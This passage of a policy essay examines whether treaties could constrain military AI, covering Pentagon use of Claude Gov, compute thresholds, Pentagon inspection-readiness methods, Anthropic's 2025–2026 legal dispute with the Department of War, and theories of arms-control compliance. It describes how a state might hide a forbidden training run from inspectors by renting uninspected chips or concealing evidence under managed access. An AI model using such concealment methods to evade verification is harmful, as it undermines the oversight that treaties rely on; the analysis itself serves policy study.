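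A civilian inspector would learn little about military use of a model by asking the company that supplied it. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security customers. The court found that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, change a model after delivery or switch it off. A safeguard in Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't see those either, so it might not know whether the military had used Claude for a forbidden purpose. It could say much more about how it had trained the model, so suppliers' records would be more useful for enforcing a limit on training than a limit on use.

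Civilian and military customers can also use the same chips, so exempting a fairly small part of a large data center could defeat the limit. Suppose an intelligence agency rents 10,000 of the 50,000 H100s in a commercial data center and lets inspectors examine only the other 40,000. At the rate assumed for the training run in Ohio, the agency's chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²³ operations a day and would pass the invented threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ in about 146 days. An electricity meter could show that the chips were busy, but probably not whether they were training a new model or running an old one.

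### How the Pentagon prepares for inspectors

Foreign inspection is possible despite military secrecy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) describes the department's program to prepare its sites for inspection. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency runs the program, and the under secretary for intelligence oversees security.

A base or contractor expecting inspectors can ask for help. The agency trains assistance teams and studies what an inspection might reveal about American secrets. The National Security Agency can lend a team specialists in protecting information systems, and the Defense Intelligence Agency can analyze what an outsider might learn from images or published research. Counterintelligence officers may also join. For a contractor's site, the part of the Pentagon that funds or administers the contract is responsible. Special access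 programs have their own central offices, which receive security guidance from the under secretary for policy.

For the data center with the locked room, a team might walk the inspectors' route beforehand and look for screens, labels or network diagrams that would identify the intelligence agency's project. Under managed access, the site could cover these and offer a chip count, a power reading and selected computing records instead. Whether that satisfied the inspectors would depend on the treaty. A power reading might be enough to confirm that a room was idle, but not to determine what a busy room was training.

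The program exists to protect secrets, and a team that can hide a lawful secret from inspectors could use the same methods to hide a violation. But commanders would have much better reasons to oppose inspections if they could not prepare for them. The program therefore makes it easier for a military to accept a treaty with inspections, though it does not give inspectors any right of entry beyond what the treaty grants.

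### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies the military can try to set limits in its contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

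Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon objected mainly over who should decide. Its spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denied any interest in it or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want a vendor to have a veto over the armed forces, which is a reasonable concern because Anthropic has no electoral mandate to decide how the country fights.

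On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

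Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

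The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law in that case covered sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The four-page assessment making the case for declaring Anthropic dangerous came instead from Michael, who had failed to get the company to sign. The department said a reorganization had given his office the work, but the department had not changed the regulation.

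On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a broader law from 2018, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant. Although the company could not alter a model already in use, it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's terms and risking a designation.

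Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open that month.

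### A contract term and a treaty duty

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's two restrictions ever stopped a military operation. The company could not enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon was obeying them. An Anthropic executive once asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation that press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

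Anthropic's main power was to refuse to sell, but Hegseth could buy from companies that had not raised the same concerns. The government still wanted some of Anthropic's products. In April, officials were discussing the new Mythos model with the company, and press reports said the National Security Agency was already deploying it. But Anthropic told the Washington court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Other suppliers will probably consider that risk when they write their own terms.

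A treaty ban would bind the government whichever company it bought from, and would cover models trained in its own laboratories. A president who wanted to escape the ban would have to withdraw from the treaty, violate it or interpret it in a self-serving way, rather than change suppliers. Other states would have a right to complain about a violation, though they might not know it had happened.

The Pentagon's preferred contract language could even help enforce a treaty. If a treaty forbade a certain use of AI and Congress made the ban part of American law, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would not allow that use, so the supplier would not have to negotiate an exception. But the government's lawyers would normally decide what was lawful, and the legal memorandum on the boat strikes shows how far they can go when a president wants to proceed. The supplier can't see the prompts, so it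 could not correct the lawyers.

A treaty might also require companies to train their models to refuse certain tasks. If a company did this today against the Pentagon's wishes, it would be using the influence over new model versions that the Washington court treated as a security risk. Congress would have to make clear that complying with the treaty was not a supply-chain risk.

### Three answers on constraint

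One answer is that a government's own procedures restrain even its secret programs. Koh and the Chayeses come closest to holding this view. The Pentagon relied on a similar idea when it argued that existing law made Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary. The best evidence for it is that Alberto Mora, working inside the Pentagon, got harsh interrogation methods suspended while they were still secret.

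The California ruling gives this answer some support, because a court held the Pentagon to its own rule about who must assess a risk. But Anthropic knew about the designation and had the money to sue, while a secret training run would rarely leave anyone in a position to sue. Files released later would count heavily against this answer if they showed that an agency had trained a forbidden model without telling its treaty lawyers, or that the lawyers had approved it using an interpretation of the treaty that the United States would reject if China offered it.

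Realists expect security agencies to escape legal limits when the stakes are high enough. Their strongest example is Biopreparat's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. For AI, they can cite the exclusions that European governments wrote into their own rules. These exclusions are weaker evidence than a treaty breach because they have other explanations, including the limits on what the EU and the Council of Europe may regulate. The realist view would be hard to defend if a military gave up a valuable AI project because of a treaty, while it still wanted the project and had no substitute. China's decision to stop nuclear testing in 1996 comes close, but its laboratories may already have had most of what they needed.

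Wasil and colleagues hold a third view, that the outcome depends largely on access and outside verification. They think strong inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies, and that the lack of them undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet record fits this view well, since Moscow admitted to the radar, which satellites could see, but not to the biological weapons program.

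Iran is a more mixed case. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran began secret nuclear work in the late 1990s. An opposition group exposed it in 2002, and international inspectors then found violations. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring, and inspectors confirmed that it kept complying for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018. Inspectors' access produced good evidence and possibly encouraged compliance, but only after someone had told them where to look.

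Governments can also take access away. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both sides said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could check the other as well as before. Verification therefore can't replace a leader's willingness to be bound, although ending inspections at least warns the other side.

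This third answer explains the record better than the other two, but its supporters could misuse it by blaming every failure on insufficient access. It would be less convincing if inspectors with full access to a country's military data centers missed a forbidden training run for years, or if archives showed that programs closed to outsiders had complied with their treaties anyway. The second finding would support Koh.

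If the third answer is right, a treaty has a better chance of constraining how militaries train large models than how they use them. Training at the scale of the Ohio run needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders might be able to detect. A finished model can run on far fewer machines inside a secret network, where even the company that made it cannot see how it is used.
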